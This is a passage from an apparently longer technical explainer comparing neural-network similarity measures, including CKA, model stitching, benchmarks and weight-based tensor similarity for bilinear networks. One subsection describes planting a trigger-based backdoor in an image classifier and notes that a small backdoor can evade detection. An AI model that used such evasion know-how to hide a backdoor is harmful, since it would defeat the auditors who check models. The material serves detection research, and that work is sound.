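A measure that ignores more transformations needs more inputs, because a flexible alignment can fit chance similarities. Williams and colleagues confirmed this on convolutional networks. One version of their distance treated every position in an image as a separate neuron and allowed rotations among all of them. The measured distance was still rising after 10,000 test images.

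CKA has a similar problem. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that its score depends on the ratio of neurons to inputs and can show spurious similarity. By a rough calculation, linear CKA on N inputs averages about D/(N + D) when the activations in two layers of D neurons are independent random numbers. Two such layers with 2,048 neurons each would score about 0.67 on 1,000 inputs and 0.02 on 100,000. Debiased versions of CKA exist, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that each such correction works for only one measure.

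### What hidden activations reveal about function

If two networks have the same activations in their last hidden layer and the same output layer, they must give the same outputs. Klabunde and colleagues therefore reason that when two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the output layers account for the whole difference. The networks computing |x| − 1 and 1 − |x|, discussed under LayerDistance, are an example of this exception, because they have identical hidden layers but outputs of opposite sign.

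The converse doesn't hold, because networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations. The original implication is also only about the representations themselves, not any particular similarity score. In the example with a CKA of 0.9999, the representations differ, but the difference barely lowers the score. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one generally can't expect representational and output-based scores to correlate.

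### Deep linear networks: the same function from almost any representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a hidden layer has in the simplest case. Their networks have one hidden layer and no activation function, so the output is W₂W₁x and the hidden activations are W₁x. For a given training set, they describe all the weights that reach the lowest possible squared error, and then pick out three subsets:

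- A *general linear solution* is any setting of the weights with the lowest training error.
- A *least-squares solution* also has the smallest possible overall map, ‖W₂W₁‖².
- A *minimum representation-norm solution* instead minimises the hidden activations plus the output weights, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X holds the training inputs.
- A *minimum weight-norm solution* minimises all the weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖².

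The differences show up even in a small network with two inputs, one hidden neuron with incoming weights u₁ and u₂, and one output with weight v. The only training example has the input (2, 0) and the target 8, so any weights with v·u₁ = 4 fit it exactly.

| Solution type | u₁ | u₂ | v | Hidden activation on the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | any t ≠ 0 | anything | 4/t | 2t |
| Least-squares | any t ≠ 0 | 0 | 4/t | 2t |
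| Minimum representation-norm | 1.41 | anything | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Minimum weight-norm | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

(In the last two rows, all signs can also flip.) The least-squares solutions all compute the same function, 4x₁, but their hidden activation can take any non-zero value. The minimum weight-norm solution also computes 4x₁, but its hidden activation is fixed up to sign.

The same pattern holds in larger networks. Let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map. Every minimum weight-norm solution then has the form

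$$W_1 = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{S}\,Q^\top,$$

where Q has perpendicular columns of length one. The activations depend on the choice of Q, but the table of pairwise similarities is XᵀVSVᵀX, in which Q has cancelled out. The training data therefore determine the table completely. Braun and colleagues call such representations *task-specific*. Minimum representation-norm solutions are task-specific as well, although their table is usually a different one.

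General and least-squares solutions are *task-agnostic*, meaning that the table depends on the particular weights. These solutions allow almost unlimited freedom in the hidden activations. For a task that placed items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant, without raising the error. It is even easier to change the function while keeping the hidden activations the same, by changing only W₂.

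### Misleading scores in linear and ReLU networks

To see how this affects common measures, Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among solutions of one type and compared hidden layers between networks with the same function and between networks with different functions. They started with *linear predictivity*, the share of variance in one layer that a linear regression on the other explains.

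Networks with the same function scored only slightly higher on average than those with different functions, and the type of solution mattered much more. When the functions differed, least-squares solutions were the best predictors and minimum weight-norm solutions the worst. The lowest scores for networks with the same function came from predicting a task-agnostic layer from a task-specific one. Task-agnostic layers carry input information that the task doesn't need, and a layer without that information can't reproduce it.

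RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever a task-agnostic network was involved. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, but the two types of task-specific network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function.

Braun and colleagues tested several pressures that might explain why trained networks so often develop similar representations. Robustness to noise in the weights forces a representation to be task-specific. Good performance on new data does not, and neither does robustness to input noise, which requires only a small overall map. With weight noise, an error in an output weight is multiplied by the hidden activation, and an error in an incoming weight by the output weight, so robustness favours keeping both the activations and the output weights small. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected loss under weight noise.

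The results carry over in part to ReLU networks. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, starting from small weights. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted class on the training set. The scores behind those classes could change, so the experiment shows only that networks with the same predicted classes can have different hidden activations.

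In a stricter experiment, Braun and colleagues took networks from eight random starts and changed them in four ways that preserve the outputs on the data: rescaling neurons, adding neurons with no outgoing weight, duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights, and altering incoming weights in directions that the training images never use. These changes too could scramble the pairwise similarities. The researchers then added noise. Altering the unused directions had made the networks more sensitive to noise in the images, so this change preserves the function only on inputs like the training data. The other three changes had made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, though duplication did less harm because the noise partly averages out.

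These experiments show which representations are possible, but not which ones training tends to find. Training from small weights may well tend to produce task-specific representations. Similar representations would then reflect a shared bias toward small weights as well as a shared function.

### When outputs are close but not equal

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks can have a tiny KL divergence between their outputs but very different activations in the last hidden layer. Their example uses classifiers that give each class a vector and score the class by the dot product of that vector with the hidden activations. In the first network, the class vectors are arranged around a circle, and the activations for each class's images cluster near that class's vector. The second network has the same arrangement but with the classes in a different order. Both networks pick the same class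 for each image, and longer class vectors make their predictions more certain. As the vectors get longer, the outputs differ only on classes with almost no probability, so the divergence shrinks even though the clusters remain in a different order.

| Length of class vectors | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons in the last hidden layer, so that they could plot the clusters. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean CCA of only 0.55, so equally good networks can have different representations. This pair doesn't show that the same is true of networks with nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between the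 two was about 1.1.

They also found a distance between outputs that does limit how much the representations can differ. It compares the log-probabilities of nearly all classes, including very unlikely ones, after dividing each class's values by their spread. If this distance is at most ε and the layer has M neurons, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. For a layer of 512 neurons, the bound rules something out only if ε is below about 0.001. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to help, even when the layer had only two neurons. On an artificial task, networks with wider hidden layers were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

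### Model stitching

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's representation. It takes the front of network f, up to layer i, and the back of network g, after layer j, and joins them with a small connector T:

$$g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$$

Training changes only the connector and leaves the weights of f and g fixed. The connector is usually an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). In a convolutional network, this map acts on the channels in the same way at every position. The score is the accuracy of the combined network divided by the accuracy of g.

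Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues found that networks trained on the same task under different conditions could be stitched with little loss of accuracy, as did Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak. Bansal and colleagues took this as support for the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to layers of different shapes and reported high accuracy in unexpected cases, including between layers far apart in depth.

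*How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2025) traces these odd results to how researchers train the connector. The standard method, *task loss matching*, adjusts the connector so that the combined network classifies correctly. *Direct matching* instead uses least squares to fit the connector's output to the activations that g itself would produce.

They trained ten residual networks and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, and checked whether each measure could find the right layer. Each layer should be most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer at the same depth in another network. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time for the residual networks, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have twelve.

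| Measure | Same network, residual | Same network, transformer | Two networks, residual | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

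With task loss matching, feeding the output of a residual network's last block back in after its first block barely reduced accuracy. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognise unusual activations. In most cases, the detector could distinguish the connector's output from the receiving network's normal activations almost perfectly. The connector was producing abnormal activations that happened to lead to the right answers. Direct matching produced normal activations whenever it achieved high accuracy.

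Direct matching also did well in tests of whether scores track the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each representation. Its average rank correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across two kinds of test, two architectures and three datasets, while those for orthogonal Procrustes ranged from not significant to 0.99. But direct matching was barely better than guessing at matching layers between transformers, as the table shows.

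### Stitching networks that use different information

A more basic doubt is whether successful stitching shows that two networks function alike. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, placed handwritten digits on backgrounds with a different colour for each digit, so that either colour or shape identified the digit. By altering the training images, they made some networks rely only on colour and others only on shape. They then connected the front of each network to the back of a shape network, at five different depths. The combined networks were always more accurate than the shape network alone.

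To rule out the possibility that the colour networks had passed on some shape information they didn't use themselves, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a network on plain patches of colour, connected it to one trained on grey digits, and trained and tested the connector on the patches. Accuracy was 100% at every depth, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

They also replaced the first network with random numbers. For each class, they drew a random vector and added noise to it to make thousands of fake activations. The table shows top-1 accuracy when they fed these clusters into a classifier trained on ImageNet, and when they connected an ImageNet network to one trained to recognise ten birds by their song.

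| Position of the join | Random clusters into ImageNet network | ImageNet network into birdsong network |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| Before block 2 | 4.1% | 19.0% |
| Before block 3 | 96.6% | 25.0% |
| Before block 4 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Before block 5 | 100% | 75.6% |
| Before the output layer | 100% | 88.4% |
| Receiving network on its own task | 76.1% | 78.0% |

Smith and colleagues think that stitching works when the first network separates the classes into clear clusters, whatever information it uses. Accuracy fell as they added more noise around the random clusters, which fits this explanation. In some of these tests, unlike in ordinary stitching, the connector learns a task that the receiving network was never trained on. The coloured-digit test doesn't have this weakness, because both networks could already solve the task used to train the connector.

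Failure to connect two layers is also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider failed task loss matching suitable evidence that the layers are *not* compatible, but Smith and colleagues note that training may have missed a good connector. Failure is therefore stronger evidence of incompatibility after a thorough search for a connector.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that standard stitching goes wrong because it doesn't account for each network's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the network's response the same. It considers task loss matching too lenient and direct matching too strict, because direct matching penalises differences that would not affect the output of later layers. As a compromise, it proposes training the connector so that all the following layers, up to the last hidden one, behave as they do in the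 original receiving network.

### Testing the measures themselves

No one knows the true similarity of two trained representations, so a benchmark has to create cases where the right answer is fairly clear. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) does this for 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between networks that differ only in their seed. Three check whether it can distinguish groups of networks trained in different ways: with correct or random labels, with or without a misleading shortcut in the data, and with different amounts of distortion applied to the inputs. The last checks whether it gives lower similarity to layers that are farther apart.

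No measure did well throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. The best for images was a little-used measure, *nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity*. For each input, it finds the closest other inputs in each representation and calculates how much the two sets overlap.

The test on individual predictions is the most relevant for measuring function. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the outputs, for one example from each field. A higher correlation is better, and 1 would be perfect.

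| Measure | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Text (BERT) | Images (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Nearest-neighbour Jaccard | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes, matrices scaled to equal size | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes, original sizes | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Permutation Procrustes | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

Even the better correlations are too weak for a representational score to replace a comparison of outputs. The two orthogonal Procrustes rows differ only in whether the researchers scaled the matrices first, but this changed the result for graphs from 0.63 to −0.18. Networks that differ only in their seed are a hard test because their outputs may not vary much. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that the tests with different training also have a weakness, since nobody can fully control what a network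 learns and the intended groups may not be the real ones.

### Predicting the scores from weights

All these measures require running both networks on the probe set. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) introduces PARIS, a network trained to predict their scores from weights and architecture. For each layer, PARIS receives a graph of all the computations leading up to that layer. Reordering neurons changes only the graph's labels. For attention heads, the graph contains the matrix products that the symmetries of transformers leave unchanged.

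PARIS learns to predict how similar two layers are from pairs that Lin and colleagues have already measured in five ways, including CKA and the disagreement between simple classifiers trained on the two layers. One version turns each layer into a list of numbers and computes the distance between the lists, so its predictions form a pseudometric and each list can be reused in other comparisons. The other version takes both layers as input together, which made its predictions more accurate, but they may violate the triangle inequality.

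Lin and colleagues tested both versions on residual networks and vision transformers that were not used to train PARIS. The version with reusable lists predicted the ranking of similarities better than other methods of its kind in three of four settings. They also used each method to pick five of 20 possible connections for stitching layers, before training any connectors. The connections picked with PARIS lost the least accuracy. Comparing a pair with PARIS was about 37 times faster than measuring its similarity directly and used about an eleventh of the peak memory, excluding the time and memory needed to train PARIS and encode each network.

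PARIS still depends on data, because it is trained to predict scores measured on one fixed probe set. Even an accurate prediction of CKA has CKA's faults, including its sensitivity to the scale of individual neurons. PARIS was also trained on particular families of image classifiers, so its accuracy on very different networks is unknown.

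## Computing similarity from weights alone in polynomial networks

For networks that compute polynomials, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give a similarity formula that uses only the two networks' weights. Unlike PARIS, it requires no training on measured scores. They call the result *tensor similarity*.

A polynomial is a sum of products of the inputs, each with its own coefficient, such as 3x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 5. Two polynomials that agree on every input must have the same coefficients. If we can compute the coefficients from a network's weights, we can compare two networks' functions by comparing their coefficients, without matching neurons or choosing a probe set.

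### Bilinear layers

The function of a ReLU network has sharp bends, which no polynomial has. A *bilinear layer* avoids them by multiplying. Each hidden neuron has two lists of incoming weights, l and r. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs with each list and outputs the product of the two sums. If d_h is the outgoing weight of neuron h, a network with one such layer and one output computes

$$f(x) = \sum_h d_h\,(l_h \cdot x)(r_h \cdot x).$$

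Adding an extra input that always equals 1 gives the network biases. Without it, reversing the sign of every input leaves the output unchanged, because both sums change sign. This limited the networks that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested with the second-largest of four numbers, which had no biases. Reversing all the signs turns the second-largest number into the third-largest, so the networks couldn't distinguish the two. On most input distributions centred on zero, their accuracy levelled off at about 50%.

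Attention heads need a similar change because ordinary attention uses softmax, which is not a polynomial, to decide how much each token attends to the others. *Bilinear attention* instead computes two sets of attention scores and multiplies them. Each score has degree 2 in the token vectors, and the head multiplies the product of the two scores by the information it passes on, which has degree 1, so the layer computes a polynomial of degree 5.

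### From weights to coefficients

Multiplying out the formula for one bilinear layer gives

$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad M = \sum_h d_h\, l_h r_h^\top.$$

The matrix M is the same whatever order the neurons are in, because it is a sum over neurons. Multiplying l by a number and dividing r by it doesn't change M either. Swapping l and r does change it, even though the function stays the same. The entries M₁₂ and M₂₁ both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum affects the output. *Symmetrising* the matrix replaces each of the two with their average:

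$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top)$$

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows why symmetrising M does not change the output. The part this removes has opposite entries on either side of the diagonal, so its contributions always cancel.

For example, a single neuron with l = (1, 1) and r = (1, −1) computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². A second network computes the same function with two neurons, one for x₁² and one for x₂², with outgoing weights 1 and −1. No reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other, since they don't even have the same number of neurons. Their matrices before symmetrising are

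$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M' = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix},$$

and symmetrising turns M into M′. Two networks with one bilinear layer compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised matrices are equal. The matrix also changes smoothly with the weights. It escapes the jumps of sorted canonical forms because it adds up the neurons' contributions and never has to put them in order.

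A network with several outputs has one matrix per output, and these matrices can be stacked into a *tensor*, an array of numbers that can have more than two indices. A polynomial of degree 4 needs a tensor with four input indices, and symmetrising it means averaging over all 24 orders of those indices.

### The average over Gaussian inputs

The simplest way to compare two symmetric matrices A and B is to multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. This gives tr(AB), where the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dividing tr(AB) by the product of the matrices' Frobenius norms gives a cosine similarity. But for the functions x₁² and x₂², whose matrices each have a single 1 in a different place and zeros elsewhere, this similarity is 0.

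Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues wanted a score that also corresponds to a comparison of outputs. They use the average product of the two outputs when every input is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Writing f for the function of A and g for that of B,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] = \sum_{i,j,k,l} A_{ij} B_{kl}\,\mathbb{E}[x_i x_j x_k x_l].$$

Isserlis' theorem gives the average on the right. Four factors can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and the average is the number of these ways in which each pair contains one input twice. So x₁⁴ averages 3, x₁²x₂² averages 1, and x₁³x₂ averages 0.

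Pairing i with j and k with l picks out the diagonal entries of both matrices and contributes tr(A)tr(B). Pairing i with k and j with l contributes the sum of A_ij·B_ij, which is tr(AB). The remaining pairing contributes the same again, because the matrices are symmetric. The total is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] = \mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B) + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB).$$

For x₁² and x₂², both traces are 1 and tr(AB) is 0, so the average product is 1. The square of each function averages 1 + 2 = 3. The Gaussian similarity is therefore 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3.

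The two scores differ because only the Gaussian score includes the average outputs. The average of f is tr(A), so tr(A)tr(B) is the product of the two average outputs, and 2tr(AB) is their covariance. The plain score is the correlation between x₁² and x₂², which is 0 because the inputs are independent. The Gaussian score is higher because neither function is ever negative, so both averages are positive.

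The formula assumes that every input is random. A bias acts as an input fixed at 1, so it adds further terms. If f also has a linear part a·x and a constant α, and g has b·x and β, the average product becomes (tr(A) + α)(tr(B) + β) + 2tr(AB) + a·b.

### Working through the layers

Stacking bilinear layers multiplies polynomials together, so L layers can produce terms of degree up to 2ᴸ, as Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and a constant input, two layers give a tensor with 785⁴ entries per output, or about 380 billion, and three layers give one with about 10²³.

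Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid building this tensor with a method from Dooms and colleagues. The method keeps only a table G, with a row for each hidden value in the first network and a column for each in the second. Each entry is the inner product of the two polynomials that its row's and column's hidden values represent. When a layer multiplies two polynomials, the inner products of the results depend only on those already in the table.

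The table starts as the identity matrix, because each input matches only itself. Let L, R and D hold a layer's two sets of incoming weights and its outgoing weights, with subscripts for the two networks. Each layer then updates the table:

$$G_{\text{new}} = D_A\Big[(L_A G L_B^\top)\odot(R_A G R_B^\top) + (L_A G R_B^\top)\odot(R_A G L_B^\top)\Big]D_B^\top$$

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. After the last layer, the diagonal of G sums to the inner product of the two networks. Repeating the procedure for each network with itself gives the norms needed for the cosine. For layers with 1,000 neurons, each table has a million entries, and each layer takes a few matrix multiplications.

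However, this procedure doesn't compute the full Gaussian average. With one layer, it gives 2tr(AB) and leaves out tr(A)tr(B), so it gives x₁² and x₂² a similarity of 0 instead of 1/3.

With more layers, it can also give a low score to two identical functions. Suppose one network's first layer computes x₁² and x₂², and its second layer multiplies them. Another network's first layer computes x₁x₂, and its second layer squares it. Both networks compute x₁²x₂². But x₁x₂ has zero inner product with both x₁² and x₂², so the table is all zeros after the first layer, and the final score is 0 even though the exact Gaussian similarity is 1.

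The procedure misses the match because it symmetrises each layer separately. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues chose this approach because symmetrising the whole tensor would require building it. A score of 1 still proves the functions are the same up to a positive factor, but for deep networks a low score doesn't prove they differ.

Exact failures of this kind may be rare. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) study networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. They show that if layers never get wider from input to output, then under mild conditions almost every such network's function determines its weights, up to the obvious symmetries. Even if the same is true of bilinear layers, near-failures would remain, because slightly changing all the weights in the example leaves the two functions almost the same and the score close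 to 0.

Dooms and colleagues also use the tables to compress a network, by finding and removing the directions in each hidden layer that contribute least to the whole tensor. They prove a limit on how much this changes the tensor. If the change is at most 10% of the tensor's size, for example, the plain cosine similarity between the original and the compressed network is at least 0.995. In a three-layer digit classifier, they removed about 70% of the hidden dimensions without losing accuracy.

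### Four experiments

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity mainly by comparing saved versions of a network from different points in its training. Three of the four experiments used a single bilinear layer, where the problem with deeper networks doesn't arise.

To test a known change, the researchers made a network forget a digit. The network classified photographs of house numbers from SVHN, a dataset taken from Google Street View. It first learned the digits 0 to 4, and each later stage of training added one digit, up to 9. After a control stage with all ten digits, the researchers removed the 9s from the training data and later put them back.

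Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with 9s from those without. The separation was sharper when the comparison used only the part of the tensor that produces the score for class 9. There, the network that had forgotten 9 resembled the networks that had never learned it, and both had a similarity of about zero to the networks that could recognize it. CKA on the outputs and cosine similarity between the raw weights showed much weaker patterns.

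One of these tests also compared networks with different seeds. The researchers trained a second network on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten, and subtracted its earlier tensor from its later one to represent what it had learned about 9s. The first network's similarity to this difference fell when it forgot 9s and recovered when it relearned them. Subtracting raw weights from a network with a different seed would be meaningless without matching neurons first.

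The modular addition experiment followed gradual change in a network trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The training set contained 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks trained on this task first memorise the training pairs and only much later start to answer the others correctly, a delay known as *grokking*. Their eventual solution represents the numbers as waves of particular frequencies. Tensor similarity divided the training run into three periods: the initial network, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the network kept changing after it had reached perfect accuracy on new pairs, with the frequencies settling only near the end of training.

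In the backdoor experiment, the researchers put a small black diamond in the upper right corner of 10% of the SVHN training images and labelled those images 9. The trained network classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. For each measure, they calculated a separation score, which is the average similarity between saved networks that are both from before or both from after the backdoor, minus the average similarity between one from before and one from after.

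| What the researchers compared | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, class 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best if the investigator knows the trigger, but they usually don't. Tensor similarity can be computed without knowing the trigger, though it does only modestly better than comparing raw weights when it covers the whole network. The score of 0.43 depends on looking at the right class. An investigator could check all ten classes, but others may shift too. The researchers have mentioned online that class 4 was also affected, perhaps because a 4 looks like a 9.

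The investigator would also need a copy of the network from before the attack. Even then, the score shows only that the function changed. To judge whether 0.24 is suspicious, the investigator would need to know how much the score changes when a network trains for the same length of time on clean images.

An exact formula can detect a backdoor that random testing would probably miss, such as the earlier example triggered by 30 white pixels. On black-and-white images, with black as 0 and white as 1, the product of those 30 pixels is 1 when all are white and 0 otherwise. Five bilinear layers are enough to compute it. Suppose the original network outputs the value of another pixel, x₁, and the copy adds this product to it. The two networks would give the same output on almost all random black-and-white images. Under Gaussian inputs, however, the product has the same average square as x₁, so the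 exact Gaussian similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the original network outputs 100x₁ instead, the similarity is 0.99995, so a backdoor that is small compared with the rest of the function can still go undetected.

The last experiment used a language model with two layers of bilinear attention and 2.9 million weights. The researchers trained it on about 4 billion tokens from the Pile and saved it 101 times during training. Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods of training with sharp transitions between them. The model's ability to predict common short sequences of tokens also kept changing through most of training. The other four measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest.

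One of those four measures compared outputs on random Gaussian inputs. In theory, this measure should agree with tensor similarity. The disagreement might come from the terms missing from the layer-by-layer procedure, or from sampling error, because a few unusually large inputs can dominate the average of a high-degree polynomial. Until someone finds the cause, the extra transitions are hard to interpret. The researchers have not yet worked out what changed in the model at those points.

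### Equal up to a positive factor

Tensor similarity is a cosine, so it ignores the overall size of the outputs. A function f and its double 2f have a similarity of 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues deliberately define equivalence this way, but it is looser than requiring the same output for every input. The difference matters for the dose-predicting network mentioned earlier and for a classifier's confidence. With two classes, scores of 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 73%, and doubling the scores to 2 and 0 raises it to 88%.

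The same inner products can also give a distance that includes size:

$$d(f, g) = \sqrt{\langle f, f\rangle + \langle g, g\rangle - 2\langle f, g\rangle}$$

When the inner product is the exact Gaussian average, this is the function-space distance from earlier, averaged over all Gaussian inputs instead of a sample. For x₁² and 2x₁², it is √(3 + 12 − 12), or about 1.7.

Tensor similarity can also be too strict for classifiers, because adding the same polynomial to every class's score changes the tensor but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the tensor's average over classes from each class's part before comparing would fix this.

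### The dispute over Gaussian inputs

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that for language models, much of the measured difference would come from how the models behave on random strings. One of the researchers replied that showing such differences is an advantage, and that anyone who disagrees can weight the inputs differently, for example by using the covariance of their own data.

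The reply makes sense for someone looking for backdoors, but Gaussian inputs don't weight all possible behaviour evenly, because high-degree terms become enormous when an input is large. For example, three bilinear layers can compute both x² and x² + 0.01x⁸. If x is a pixel's brightness, between 0 and 1, the two functions never differ by more than 0.01. Their Gaussian similarity is only 0.48, because the x⁸ term dominates for the occasional input of 3 or 4.

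The modular addition network shows a different problem. It has 226 inputs, 113 for each number, and exactly one input in each group is on. Leaving biases aside, each output has 25,651 coefficients. Of these, 12,656 multiply two different inputs from the same group, and that product is always zero for a real problem. Almost half the coefficients therefore affect the similarity but none of the network's answers. Using the covariance of the real inputs wouldn't solve this, because samples from a Gaussian with that covariance still have many inputs on at once.

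The single-layer formula is easy to adapt to a chosen input covariance. If the inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ, the average product becomes tr(AΣ)tr(BΣ) + 2tr(AΣBΣ). For x₁² and x₂², raising the correlation between the two inputs from 0 to 0.9 raises the similarity from 0.33 to 0.87. But the score then depends on a dataset, which the method was meant to avoid. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) accepts a similar dependence in a related problem, treating the faithfulness of an explanation of a network as relative to the inputs that matter to the person using it.

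The test on nine input distributions, described earlier, is weaker support for the Gaussian choice than it seems. On six of the eight distributions where tensor similarity closely tracked output similarity, the networks were at most about 50% accurate because they couldn't tell x from −x. Networks exceeded 90% accuracy on only three distributions, including the one where the match was poor.

### How well bilinear networks perform

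Tensor similarity doesn't apply to networks with ReLU or softmax attention. For ReLU, the main obstacle is depth. With one hidden layer and no biases, the average product of two ReLU neurons' outputs under Gaussian inputs has an exact formula that depends only on the lengths of their weight vectors and the angle between them. But that layer's outputs aren't Gaussian, so the formula doesn't apply to the next layer.

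The method's usefulness therefore depends on whether people will train polynomial networks. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that language models in use still have gated layers by default. The usual kind, SwiGLU, differs from a bilinear layer only in passing one of the two sums through Swish, a smooth function that isn't a polynomial, before multiplying them.

Three studies compared these layers inside transformers with ordinary softmax attention. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) trained models to fill in missing stretches of text. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison in a test of many proposed improvements. Pearce and colleagues trained smaller models on simple children's stories. Lower loss is better, and losses are comparable only within a row.

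| Study | ReLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | 1.677 | 1.648 | 1.636 |
| Fedus and colleagues | 1.838 | 1.798 | 1.789 |
| Pearce and colleagues | not tested | 1.337 | 1.321 |

In Shazeer's test, bilinear layers beat ReLU and came close to SwiGLU. Their log loss was 0.012 higher than SwiGLU's, which means the typical probability they gave to the correct token was about 1% lower. In the test by Pearce and colleagues, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training, but the gap almost vanished when both had the same computing time. On SVHN, Dooms and colleagues found that bilinear networks with one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks.

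An existing model can also be converted to use bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, by gradually making its Swish activations linear during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change. The attention layers still used softmax, so tensor similarity would not cover the whole converted model.

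Replacing softmax attention is the less tested step. *PolySketchFormer* (2023) found that attention based on polynomials of degree 4 or higher performed about as well as softmax, but bilinear attention has a lower degree because it multiplies only two scores. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models with about 500 million weights on web text. Switching from SwiGLU to bilinear layers made almost no difference. When bilinear attention also replaced softmax attention, the model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss and had about 10% more weights.

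Riggs, who also worked on tensor similarity, estimates that the true figure for bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. Smaller models with bilinear attention did much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings that other people had tuned for softmax models of that size. The larger models also rescaled some values inside attention in a way that isn't polynomial, so they don't fully meet the method's requirements. All of these models are far smaller than the leading language models, and a disadvantage of a few per cent could grow or disappear at that larger scale.

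## Ranking models, following training and setting thresholds

Researchers have tried all three of the uses that Kutomanov lists, mostly with measures that compare outputs.

### When two measures give different orders

Two measures can put the same models in different orders if they count different kinds of difference.

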